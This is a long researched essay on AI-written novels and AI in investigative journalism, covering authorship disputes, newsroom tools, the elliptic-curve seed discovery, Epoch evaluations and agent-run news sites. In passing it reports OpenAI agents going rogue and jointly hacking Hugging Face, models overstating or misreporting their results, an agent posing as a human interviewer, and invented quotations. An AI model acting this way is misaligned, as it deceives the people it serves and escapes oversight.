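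The academy's president, Philippe Claudel, later said that everything pointed the same way, whichever detector one used (RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026)). Agreement between detectors is weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses, because the programs may all react to the same features of the prose. A high percentage also does not establish how much of a book AI wrote. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) stresses that such figures are software outputs that nobody has checked against a known share of AI-written text. It adds that, according to Pangram's documentation, the detector is not meant to assess AI translations and can make errors when the text comes from a PDF.

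The evidence became stronger on 21 October, when Orélien's Canadian publisher, Les Éditions du Boréal, confirmed that he had used AI. Boréal also permanently stopped working with him (Chauvin, *Affaire Thélyson Orélien*, 2026). Orélien still denied using AI and insisted that he had written the book himself (RTL, *Le livre a été écrit par moi*, 2026). The German publisher Rowohlt has since cancelled its edition, planned for spring 2027, citing undisclosed use of AI, according to *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) on Entangled Text, a news page run by a company that sells AI writing tools.

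Boréal confirmed the use of AI, which could mean anything from asking a model to smooth a few paragraphs to asking it for 300 pages.

Claudel gave accusations of plagiarism against Orélien as a further reason for the exclusion, but proof of copying in one text doesn't show that a model wrote another. Kalache (2026), in *Monde du livre*, writes that critics mixed older, documented plagiarism in several of his texts with the claim that AI had written the whole novel. She also accuses literary institutions of blaming an author to protect their own authority, and thinks that racial prejudice made people quicker to suspect a Black writer.

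### A denial with drafts

In November 2026, Kathryn O'Connor Mertens denied allegations that she used AI to write her novel *Wild Horse Country*, which her agent had reportedly dropped. She says she has drafts, handwritten notes and research to show that she wrote it herself, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*.

A series of dated drafts could be much more useful evidence than a detector's percentage, because it shows how scenes changed and which ideas the author abandoned. Drafts aren't conclusive, since someone could ask a model for rough drafts or copy its text by hand, but convincingly forging a year's work would take considerable effort. An agent's decision to drop a book, by contrast, doesn't establish who wrote it.

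### What sales and acceptance can prove

The praise for the Goncourt contender *C'était ça ou mourir* can't be counted for or against AI until it is clear how much of the book a model wrote. If a model wrote 95 percent of it with little human editing, the book would be the best evidence so far that AI can write a novel that literary professionals admire. If the author wrote it and used a model to tidy the sentences, it would show only that AI can copy-edit competently.

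Before the accusations, critics praised the novel and it sold well, so Hart reasonably asks whether those who now dislike it hate the book or hate AI. The experiments with author labels suggest that a label alone can lower people's opinion of a text, so the later hostility is poor evidence that the novel is bad.

Hart answers her critics by saying that her books sell and that readers return books that are rubbish. This is decent evidence that her novels satisfy many romance readers, who often want familiar plots. It is much weaker evidence that AI-written novels would satisfy readers of literary fiction, who tend to value originality more.

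Chakrabarty's team looked for phrases of five or more words, such as "The question circled his mind like a vulture", that appear in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a large snapshot of the web. These phrases covered 41.6 percent of the text in the 200 top-earning books with substantial AI text, 37.2 percent in the 200 top-earning books with none, and 19.1 percent in 200 books that had won or been nominated for major literary awards. By this measure, human-written bestsellers in self-published genre fiction are much closer to the AI ones than to prize-winning novels. The overlap doesn't prove that any of the books copied another.

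The known cases also can't give a success rate. Suppose publishers have accepted five AI-written novels. If authors submitted 50, the rate would be 10 percent, but if they submitted 50,000, it would be 0.01 percent. Editors reject most bad manuscripts without asking who wrote them, so AI's failures rarely become news. An AI novel that fools everyone doesn't become news either, because readers and critics count it as a human success.

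## Which parts of an investigation can AI do?

An investigation has to show where each fact came from, whereas a novel can succeed without anyone knowing how its author wrote it. Most investigations go through the same stages. Reporters form a suspicion, get and read records, link the people and money in them, and test the suspicion. They also interview people, check every claim and write the story. These stages rarely happen in this order.

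AI is most useful in the middle of an investigation, when there are more documents than a team could read and compare by hand. It can sometimes suggest or test a suspicion. It helps much less with getting records that someone is withholding. Interviewing people and taking responsibility for the published facts are separate problems.

*AI Applications in Investigative Journalism* (June 2026), a review of 44 academic and industry studies by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), also concludes that AI greatly expands the amount of data reporters can handle but doesn't replace their core work. Most of the studies relied on interviews, focus groups or single projects, so they are better evidence of how reporters use these tools than of how accurate the tools are. CNTI also defines AI broadly, and some of its best examples are older programs built for one task, not chatbots.

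### From scanned pages to a searchable archive

Suppose a source gives a newspaper 100,000 documents from a construction company, including scanned invoices, emails and bank statements. Optical character recognition (OCR) first turns each scanned page into text. Faint photocopies and handwriting cause mistakes, and one misread digit can turn a payment of 10,000 into one of 70,000 with no sign of an error.

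The software then builds an index of the words on every page, so a search takes seconds. Both steps are older than today's language models. The Panama Papers investigation used them on millions of documents, and CNTI considers the job impossible for human teams without them. Datashare, a free program from ICIJ, lets reporters index and search documents on their own computers, which matters when a leak could expose its source.

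An ordinary search finds only the words a reporter types, so searching for "bribe" would miss an email that offers "a little something for the inspector". Search by meaning avoids this problem by using embeddings, the lists of numbers that researchers also use to compare stories. The software converts every passage and the reporter's question into such lists, then returns the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, built a search tool called Re-Source to find useful details in thousands of messages from its readers. It has now made the tool available to other newsrooms (Chiueh, 2026, *We’ve Built a Tool to Organize Thousands of Reader Submissions*).

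Next, a model extracts names, dates and amounts into a table. One row might record that the company paid €8,000 to "J. Keller Consulting" on 3 March. Reporters can sort and add up such rows, which they can't do with a folder of invoices.

To trace money, the software has to work out whether a J. Keller in the records is the Jon Keller on the city's planning committee. Fuzzy matching helps by accepting names that are nearly the same. A simple version counts the single-letter changes needed to turn one name into another, so "Jon Keller" and "John Kellar" are two changes apart.

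A program that matches records by name can link different people or companies whose names happen to match. Comparing 100,000 names in the leak with 100,000 names in a public register produces 10 billion pairs. If the program wrongly matched one pair in a million, it would create 10,000 false links. Good systems also compare dates of birth, addresses or company numbers, and reporters still have to confirm any link they want to publish.

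A language model can then answer questions about the archive, usually through retrieval-augmented generation. The software finds the passages most relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. If the software stores each passage with its document and page number, the answer can cite the source page for every statement.

Without those citations, the system would be nearly useless for journalism, because models sometimes produce plausible figures that aren't in the documents. Reporters still need to check each cited page, because it may not support the statement. The citations also can't lead them to relevant pages that the search missed.

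### Five thousand errors

Suppose a model reads all 100,000 records and decides whether each shows a payment to a public official. If it is right 95 percent of the time, it makes 5,000 errors, and they look just like its 95,000 correct answers.

The effect of these errors depends on how rare the payments are. Suppose only 200 records show such a payment, and the model is equally accurate on records with and without one.

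| | Model flags the record | Model doesn't flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to an official | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| No such payment | 4,990 | 94,810 | 99,800 |
| Total | 5,180 | 94,820 | 100,000 |

Only 190 of the 5,180 flagged records, or 3.7 percent, are real. A newspaper that published the model's total would overstate the number of payments about 26 times.

The model still saves a lot of work. At five minutes a record, checking everything it flagged would take about 430 hours, compared with more than 8,300 for the whole archive.

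The 10 payments it missed are harder to find. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged records would contain 0.1 missed payments on average, so the reporters would probably find none. Missing them hardly affects a story about how common the payments are, but if the story depends on one payment to the mayor, there is a 1 in 20 chance of missing it.

Real errors are also less evenly spread than this. A model might read typed invoices almost perfectly but fail on most handwritten receipts, which may contain the evidence of bribery. Errors probably also vary by language, since CNTI reports that these tools work best in English and often fail in other languages.

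Errors also build up from one step to the next. If OCR, extraction and matching were each 95 percent accurate and their errors were independent, all three would be right for only about 86 percent of records.

*The Atlanta Journal-Constitution* did something similar on a real archive when it investigated doctors' sexual misconduct. According to CNTI, the paper's software picked out roughly 6,000 likely cases from over 100,000 regulatory documents. A newsroom can read 6,000 documents, though it takes a lot of work.

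### What newsrooms have found this way

*The New York Times* built an "Epstein Files Engine" to help its reporters with millions of pages of files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. According to *Hacks/Hackers Recaps AI and Investigative Journalism Forum at The New York Times* (2026), the team says its standard for verifying leads "worked precisely because most leads did not survive it." Given the table above, this high failure rate is expected. A tool that produces many weak leads is still useful if it also finds a few good ones and reporters screen out the rest.

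A system in California has also helped reporters find leads. CalMatters, a non-profit newsroom, runs a database called Digital Democracy that records every word state legislators say in hearings, every vote they cast and every campaign contribution they receive. GIJN's *Tips for Using AI as a Reporting Tool to Uncover Wrongdoing* describes how a model searches this database for possible stories, such as a legislator who votes against the interests of a major donor.

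The model detected that some legislators avoided voting "no" on controversial bills by not voting at all. The bills failed, and nobody had to answer for opposing them. Reporters then investigated for months, and their story changed how legislators behaved.

Counting missed votes doesn't require much intelligence, but apparently nobody had been doing it, partly because many local newsrooms no longer send anyone to the state capitol. CalMatters staff also gave the model a lot of help. They decided that patterns of abstention were worth looking for, and they retrained the model on journalists' feedback because its first leads were "boring". They also correct the speakers' names in the AI transcripts every day.

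Smaller newsrooms can use ready-made tools. Blue Ridge Public Radio used Google's Pinpoint, which organizes and searches uploaded files, to investigate why a plan to turn a former Ramada Inn into homes for homeless people failed. Wilson says in *Work smarter, dig deeper* that the station worked with hundreds of court records. One reporter could read that many, so Pinpoint probably made the investigation easier but wasn't essential to it.

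Journalists in East Africa used fuzzy matching to connect government records with leaked documents and revealed collusion over municipal contracts. They also did extensive checking by hand, according to CNTI.

Older software sometimes extracts data from documents more reliably than generative AI. When CalMatters tried to digitize disclosure forms, generative AI made too many errors, so the newsroom went back to PDF Plumber, a free program written by a journalist. PDF Plumber follows fixed rules, so if it misreads a box on one form, it will probably misread the same box on every similar form. A reporter who spots the mistake once can then correct it everywhere.

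For similar reasons, many investigative teams choose decision trees over more powerful neural networks. A decision tree sorts records by a series of simple questions, such as whether a payment exceeds €5,000 and whether the recipient's company is less than a year old. A reporter can follow these questions and defend the result to an editor or a lawyer. CNTI also reports that some newsrooms have abandoned AI tools that were good at spotting anomalies, because they couldn't rely on the output.

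### When the evidence isn't in the data

A team in Norway spent more than two years analysing official records of fishing trips, which list each boat's catch by species, weight, time and area. The team planned to compare the catches with the boats' quotas and look for false reports. GIJN reports that it found no clear discrepancies and turned the data into a search tool for journalists instead.

The boats may have been honest, but if a crew left enough fish out of its report to fit the quota, no analysis of the reported catch and the quota could reveal it. A reporter would need evidence from outside the database, such as a buyer's receipts or a deckhand's account.

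The main limit on AI at these stages is new information that isn't yet in digital form, which, CNTI writes, current systems "can neither produce nor verify." One of CNTI's own examples suggests that this claim is slightly too strong, because a model helped create evidence that nobody had before. Researchers working with the Dutch magazine *De Groene Amsterdammer* set up fake TikTok accounts and had a model that can interpret images behave like a user. Within minutes, TikTok was promoting eating-disorder content to the accounts.

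The method works on TikTok because anyone can open an account and see what happens, but outsiders can't examine a company's private contracts this way. Journalists have to request data, negotiate for it, buy it or collect it from websites before they can analyse it, and AI can help with only some of this. In one study, eight German investigative journalists particularly wanted tools that would monitor websites for changes and collect local government records.

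Reporters can lose access even to data that is for sale. News organizations relied on commercial satellite images to check strikes during the war between Iran and the US and Israel, until Planet Labs restricted access at the US government's request. A model that is better at recognizing bomb craters doesn't help reporters who can't get the images.

Cost limits the use of AI too. Each investigation needs different records and often its own software, so a newsroom may spend months on a tool it uses once. CNTI concludes that AI tends to be worthwhile only when data is central to the story and simpler methods won't work. *A Case Study in Pivoting* (Fitoz, 2026) reports that non-profit groups still struggle to find the resources to investigate leaked data, even with AI.

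### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

The strongest example of AI establishing a hidden fact comes from cryptography. In 2000, the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that now help secure much of the web. Each came with a "seed", a long number from which a fixed procedure calculated part of the curve. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without saying where they came from, and some people suspected it had chosen them to produce curves it could secretly break.

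People had tried the usual methods of investigation. The cryptographer Steve Weis filed a public records request, and NIST replied in 2019 that it had no relevant documents. Their correspondence is in MuckRock's *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*. Another cryptographer, Filippo Valsorda, later offered a bounty for the answer.

The best lead was a recollection that Jerry Solinas, a long-time NSA employee who died in 2023, had made the seeds from a joke sentence and then forgotten it. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes one version of the sentence, "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". He would have put it through a hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking number. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so searchers had to guess the exact sentence.

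In October 2026, an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the joke sentence. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the model solved it in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator that someone had started with the current time, so guessing joke sentences could never have worked.

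In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) confirmed the answer by writing his own version of the procedure. When he started the generator with the time 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd seed it produced was the published seed for P-256, one of the most important curves. A seed has 160 binary digits, so a match by chance is practically impossible.

The discovery also makes a backdoor much less likely. Even if the NSA could have picked any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves from each, it would have had about a billion (2^30) options. The best-known theory of how it could have planted a weak curve required 2^70, about a trillion times as many.

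The procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda and the Anthropic team couldn't explain why half are missing.

This is a success under the broad definition of investigative work, which includes facts that nobody had pieced together. The model found something experts had sought for years and showed that an insider's story was wrong. It didn't work entirely alone, since a person chose the question and left out the misleading clue, and Valsorda credits ten people at Anthropic, including Weis, with solving the riddle.

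The problem also suited a computer unusually well, because the seeds were public and anyone with the right idea could confirm it by running a short program. Most investigations have no such test. Even if a bank record proves that a minister's brother received €8,000, a reporter can't run a program to confirm that the minister knew about it.

### Picking out the finding that matters

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI's progress, has tested models on work where the right answer is less clear-cut. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks based on its employees' work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). None of the tasks was journalism, but a research article, like an investigation, requires deciding what the evidence shows and which part of it is important.

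The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees, but Epoch would have rejected the result of every task or sent it back for revision. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the score doesn't mean AI could do 65 percent of the work. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement.

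AI can mistake a fault in its own method for a finding, which would be particularly serious in an investigation. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but limited the length of their output so tightly that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An AI assisting a reporter might similarly find that a fifth of a city's contracts have no named supplier and call it a cover-up, when its own software had failed to read that part of the form.

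Models also struggled to decide what to leave out. When Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its style and asked for a graphic, the model crammed in too much information to make a clear point, while a human designer produced a simple chart. Models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. They did better at routine work. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it in its own work.

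Newer models haven't changed the overall result. Epoch has also tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

These weaknesses don't contradict the elliptic-curve result, where the question was fixed and a wrong idea would have failed as soon as someone tested it. In an open-ended investigation, someone can pursue a weak first idea for months, because nearly any large archive contains something that seems to support it. Reporters have to look for innocent explanations too, and drop a theory they may have grown fond of.

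Models can also overstate what they have found. In another Epoch test, they tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, and sums up the results as "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". An editor who read only the models' write-ups would have overrated the work.

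AI may be better at finding mistakes than at finding stories, at least when it can check a claim by running a program. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which hundreds of AI agents spent twelve weeks writing studies and reviewing one another's work. The agents checked studies reliably when they ran the underlying code, but they produced few new ideas. They also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to their source files.

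A newsroom could likewise ask that every figure in a draft be traceable to a row in a table, and every row to a scanned page. A second program could then redo all the sums overnight, leaving reporters to check whether the pages are authentic and whether the story's interpretation of the figures is right.

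## Could AI publish an investigation without human reporters?

A few outlets already use AI to publish news every day without human reporters. Investigations are much harder, because someone has to persuade people to reveal what they know, prove it is true, and defend the story against a possible lawsuit. Agents, which are programs that use a language model to browse, send emails and do other tasks on their own, have removed some of the practical obstacles but have done little to address the need for trust.

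*Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) describes several news outlets built around AI agents. The database Jindex.ai lists about 30 such outlets worldwide. One of them, the American site RuntimeWire, reported three hours before Wired that over 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had gone rogue and worked together to hack the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed this at a security conference in Las Vegas, which nobody from RuntimeWire attended. The site's founder, Ryan Merket, noticed the disclosure in a live transcript and gave it to his agents, which checked it against official materials and records of the incident. The first version went online about six minutes later.

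This was a real scoop, but Merket was the one who recognized the news, and OpenAI was announcing it from a stage. Hamilton defines investigative reporting as reporting on things someone wants to keep secret.

The Italian site Redazione Zero has gone further, since no human chooses or reviews its articles. Agents gather the news each morning, write and check the articles, and can block any that fail the checks. But its publisher, Emilio Salmeri, has banned crime and court reporting, a rule that would exclude many investigations. He says the rules should be strictest where his own responsibility is greatest.

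### Getting people to talk

Lack of trust is the main obstacle to finding sources. *The bots can write. Nobody will talk* (Pachal, 2026) describes an agent called Winnie, which asked Pachal, the editor of a newsletter on AI and media, for freelance work and offered to interview people. Winnie had sent 113 emails to 63 organizations. Its only reply came from Pachal, and it got no interviews.

This was only one agent, and plenty of human freelancers get ignored too. But Pachal also cites 13 experiments by University of Arizona researchers, with more than 5,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use consistently lowered trust, even for a scheduling email. Saying that a human had reviewed the work didn't help. In a survey by the British regulator Ofcom, 56 percent of adults said they trusted AI-written news less than human-written news, the news agency Xinhua reported in *英调查：约五分之一英国成年人使用AI获取新闻*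 (2026).

Interviewing skill is probably a smaller problem. Amanda Hoover of Business Insider built an agent that conducted live video interviews and told people it was an AI. According to Pachal, it flattered them and failed to ask some obvious follow-up questions. A better model might avoid both faults. But Hoover's subjects had agreed to talk because they knew her and because the interviews were an experiment about AI.

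An agent may do better if it pretends to be human. *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (Johnston, 2026) investigates The Wire by Acutus, an anonymous American news site whose code refers to an "AI interviewer". A Harvard Business School professor had written that he was pleased to share his thoughts with the site. Johnston concludes from the code that the professor had been answering questions from software.

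The professor risked nothing by commenting on hiring practices. A nurse who suspects a surgeon of falsifying records could lose her job for talking, so she needs to believe that the reporter will still keep a promise in six months. If she discovers that the reporter is a program that lied about being human, she will probably stop talking.

### Protecting sources and being there

Protecting a source is mainly a problem of law and security. Many countries give journalists some right not to name their sources, but legislators wrote these laws for people, and it isn't clear that a court would extend the right to an AI agent's records. Those records may also be on an AI company's servers, where the newsroom can't control who sees them. A newsroom can reduce this risk by running a model on its own computers.

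AI agents have one advantage in protecting sources, since nobody can follow them to a meeting. But some reporters have gone to jail rather than name a source, and sources have no comparable reason to rely on an agent. Someone might also write a message that tricks the agent into revealing a source's name.

The obstacle to investigating events that nobody records is access. RuntimeWire could cover a conference from a distance because there was a transcript, but none exists of how staff at a care home treat residents at night. An agent could phone the home, search for complaints online or pay someone to visit, but a visitor who looks around, asks questions and takes notes is working as a human reporter.

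### Putting the allegation to its subject

AI agents can easily send an allegation to the person it concerns. But doing this fairly takes skill, and that person has to trust that their answer could still change the story.

Acutus shows how AI reporting can go wrong. In April 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode received a request for comment from a "Michael Chen" at the site. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) notes that the email asked loaded questions and gave the title of an article that supposedly hadn't been written yet. In another article, Acutus reported that an organization had "privately indicated" that it no longer worked with a critic of the AI industry. Johnston questions whether the site's agent respected the difference between on-the-record and off-the-record remarks.

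A better agent could send the subject neutral questions and allow reasonable time for an answer. Deciding what to do next is difficult if the subject replies with a new document that seems to explain everything, because someone then has to judge whether the document is authentic and whether to drop a story that may have taken a year.

### Lawyers and mistakes

A model can help with legal review by marking each damaging sentence as needing evidence. But in many countries, a publisher's defence against a libel claim depends partly on the steps it took to check the story, so an automatic check is of little use in court if nobody acted on the results.

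Acutus had such a check, software that scored articles for the accuracy of quotations and sources. Johnston found the results in data the site had left public. The overall status of 42 of the 94 articles was "needs_revision", yet the site published them. Some of these labels may date from before someone fixed the problems, but in the median article, the operator dealt with all the flagged problems within 44 seconds of resolving the first one and published 10 seconds later.

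(Johnston also argues that a political group funded mainly by OpenAI's president and an OpenAI investor is behind the site. This rests on shared clients and similar talking points, and is much less certain than the evidence about how the site works.)

When a story is wrong, the person it harmed needs someone to complain to or sue. A model has no money to pay damages and no career to lose. Merket and Salmeri both accept responsibility for what their agents publish, and Merket puts his name on every RuntimeWire article. So the law doesn't necessarily prevent a company from publishing an investigation without human reporters, as long as somebody is willing to take the legal risk.

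A publisher who accepts responsibility may still lack independence. Merket told Kate Knibbs of Wired that he asks companies for comment before publishing and had made three corrections. He also said that his agents had found some real scoops about startups. The stories were accurate, but he withdrew them when the companies asked, as a favour from one founder to another. Better models would not have kept the stories online, because the decision to withdraw them was his.

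### How often AI gets the news wrong

The most detailed figures come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from the broadcasters' audiences and included "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" and "Is Türkiye in the EU?" Journalists then rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and whether they separated opinion from fact.

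They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, and at least a minor one in 81 percent.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant problem with sources |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant problem falls to about 34 percent. The assistants were almost equally accurate, with significant errors of fact or quotation in 18 to 22 percent of their answers. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12 percent significantly misquoted someone. In one answer about a strike by Birmingham's bin collectors, Perplexity apparently made up two quotations and altered a third.

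The assistants also hardly ever declined to answer. They refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, including extra ones that individual broadcasters had added.

These figures are fairly old, and the study has no human baseline. The broadcasters want AI companies to give them more control over their content, so they aren't neutral judges. Each prompt included a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have made sourcing harder.

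In the BBC's own tests, the share of AI assistants' answers with significant problems fell from 51 percent in December 2024 to 37 percent about six months later. The real improvement may have been larger, because the first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used only free ones.

The EBU doesn't appear to have repeated the study in 2026, but a company called Forum AI ran a similar one, asking ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI also found that 90 percent of these answers "failed", but that figure includes bias and the choice of sources, which are partly matters of opinion. The two studies used different questions and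 standards, so the results don't show that chatbots have become less accurate since 2025.

Both studies tested ordinary chatbots. A system built for investigations, with a second program that checks every claim against its source, should make fewer errors, though neither study shows how many fewer.

### From a summary to an accusation

An error rate that is tolerable in a summary can be far too high for an accusation. Suppose an investigative article makes 40 factual claims, and a system gets each one right 99 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, about a third of such articles would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^40). For 99 percent of the articles to be entirely correct, the system could get only about one claim in 4,000 wrong.

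One wrong name or date in an accusation can damage an innocent person, and it gives a guilty one an excuse to dismiss everything else. Most errors in a summary do little harm, and a reader who needs to be sure can check the fact.

Even a small error can matter. One of the BBC's questions was about Peter Sullivan, who spent more than 38 years in prison before a court quashed his murder conviction. ChatGPT answered that Merseyside Police had reopened the investigation after his exoneration, but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation had begun while the appeal was still under way.

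In a summary, this is a mistake about the order of two events, but publishing it in an investigation of the police would mean accusing them of not looking for the real killer until a court had embarrassed them. The BBC journalist who rated the answer called it "materially unfair to Merseyside Police".

### Invented quotations and invented reporters

Professional editors don't always catch AI's inventions. *AI in journalism*, Press Gazette's running list of such cases (Tobitt, 2026), reports that *The New York Times* published an AI-generated summary of the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation, though he had never said the words.

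Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth* went through five rounds of editing, with more than 4,000 tracked changes. He then discovered that 26 of its quotations were faulty, as he describes in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026). An editor can improve every sentence in a book without noticing a made-up quotation, because it can read as well as a real one. To catch it, someone has to check it against the recording or the original text.

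In other cases, the reporter was invented. *Wired* and *Business Insider* published articles under the name Margaux Blanchard, supposedly a freelancer, then replaced them with editor's notes in 2025. Blanchard had also pitched a story about Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado, to Jacob Furedi, the editor of a newsletter called *Dispatch*. According to *The Mill*, a Manchester news publication, Furedi looked up the town and found that it didn't exist. The clue at *Wired* was an invoice that didn't match Blanchard's name. A similar mismatch led the *Mississippi Free Press* to discover that an AI-written opinion column was credited to a fake author.

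The website Space Daily invented a NASA engineer so it could put her name on its articles, according to Tangermann (2026) in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer*. Vice, Forbes and others quoted an art therapist who turned out to be AI-generated (Waugh, *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, 2026).

The writing rarely gave these fakes away. Furedi couldn't find the town online, and Wired looked at an invoice. Johnston became suspicious of Michael Chen partly because he couldn't find any trace online of Chen at Acutus. These are only the cases that somebody caught, so they may make fakes look easier to detect than they are.

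The number of attempts seems to be growing. Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline* (2026), by an editor at a science publication, describes an influx of AI-written pitches. Some agents now disclose that they are AI, including several that applied to Pachal. Disclosure is much better than a false name, but an editor still has to check everything these agents submit.

### Is the writing good enough?

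The writing is probably the easiest part of an investigation to automate. In *A replay of the “are bloggers journalists?” debate but with AI*, Ingram thought RuntimeWire's article about the OpenAI hack was clearer and more comprehensive than many technology stories written by people. Pachal asked an agent called Ash for a 500-word guide to a piece of office software and thought the result might be publishable after a full fact-check and some editing.

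Neither was a blind test, since both men knew that AI had written the text, and Ash's guide required no original reporting. Even in a proper blind test, readers could judge whether an article is easy to follow and seems credible, but they usually couldn't tell whether it is true. The editors who accepted Margaux Blanchard's stories took a kind of blind test, and they found the stories credible.

To test original reporting, researchers would have to give human and AI teams the same tip and amount of time. They could then count how many of each team's new facts were confirmed by an independent check.

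Stock phrasing matters less in news than in a novel. Most news reports already follow a formula, with the most important facts first. Readers rarely mind if two articles about council budgets have the same structure, because they want to know whether their taxes are going up. They get much less from a novel with the same structure as the last one.

Storytelling habits can do more harm. When broadcasters asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Copilot told the German broadcaster ZDF that "other sources emphasize that context is crucial". It cited a ZDF photo gallery that didn't specifically address the question. A vague phrase like this sounds fair but can create a false balance by suggesting serious evidence on the other side. If 40 bank records show that a mayor took bribes and the mayor denies it, a fair article should report the denial but give it less weight than the records.

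The same answer mixed up the debate about the salute with Musk's resignation as an adviser to President Trump, implying that one had caused the other. A causal link makes a tidier story than two unrelated events. The Finnish broadcaster Yle also found that assistants often combined articles from different dates into a misleading narrative. StoryScope found tidy plots and stated morals in AI fiction, where they are at worst dull, but a tidy plot in an investigation can lead readers to mistake a coincidence for a conspiracy.

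AI news answers can have ready-made morals too. In an answer for the Spanish broadcaster RTVE, ChatGPT called Marine Le Pen's situation "a turning point in French politics" without attributing this view to anyone. A BBC journalist complained that Gemini had filled a gap in the evidence with explanation when the correct answer was "we don't know". Investigations often end with a gap like this, such as when reporters can prove that money left a company but not who received it. A writer who needs a satisfying ending will be tempted to name someone without proof.

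### Places with no reporter

The best argument for AI investigations is that many places would otherwise have none. If no journalist reads a town's contracts, an agent that finds half of the suspicious ones is a big improvement. Agents can also search places that few reporters have time to check. RuntimeWire's agents found their scoops about startups by searching company websites.

Somebody still has to verify what the agents find. Suppose they read the records of 1,000 councils and produce 200 leads a month, of which 10 are real. If each lead takes a day to check, checking them all would take 200 days of work a month, or about ten full-time reporters. That is far fewer than it would take to cover 1,000 councils in person, so the agents would still be very useful. But publishing all 200 leads unchecked would mean making 190 false or unsupported accusations.

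Such mistakes would also last longer in a town without reporters, because no rival newspaper would correct them. The person accused of corruption may be the only one who knows the story is wrong, and readers have little reason to believe that person's denial.

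## Are the limits permanent, and are they narrowing?

Some limits on AI reporting may last as long as people prefer to confide in people, since better models won't necessarily make a nurse willing to trust a program with her secrets. A permanent limit on AI novels is less obvious. Writers who doubt that AI will ever write a good one make three main arguments: a prompt leaves out most of the choices a novel requires, writing draws on the writer's own life, and a program trained to predict text will tend to produce predictable prose.

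None of these arguments proves the limits are permanent, but the record since 2025 doesn't show them disappearing. Newer models use fewer stock words, and reviewers find some of them easier to read. There is much less evidence that their stories are becoming more varied or better constructed.

### Thousands of choices

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made the best-known case against AI fiction in his 2024 New Yorker essay, *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*. He argues that art results from making many choices. A 10,000-word story requires roughly 10,000 choices, while a 100-word prompt contains about 100, so the program has to supply the rest.

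This is a good argument that someone who types a short prompt hasn't written the story. It shows that the story will be bad only if the program's choices are worse than a writer's. Henry Oliver similarly objects on his blog, The Common Reader, that AI can make very different choices itself. The evidence is mixed. GPT-5 wrote quite varied chapters when Wilkens gave it biographies of invented authors, but models told only "Write a story" keep writing about lighthouses.

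Tim Boucher, who writes and paints, objects that he is hardly aware of choosing anything when his work is going well, but Chiang explicitly included unconscious choices. In *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art* (2024), Matteo Wong accepts that artists have good reason to be angry about AI but argues that AI art is real, if not revolutionary.

In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *A.I. and Art*, Chiang also imagines a program that could help someone write a good novel. The user might have to write 100,000 words of prompts to get a different 100,000 words, and could perhaps deserve to be called the author. Chiang doubts that companies like OpenAI want to sell a program that takes so much work to use, but that is a claim about business, and a company could disprove it by selling one. Coral Hart's chapter outlines for her romances already fall between a 100-word prompt and Chiang's 100,000 words.

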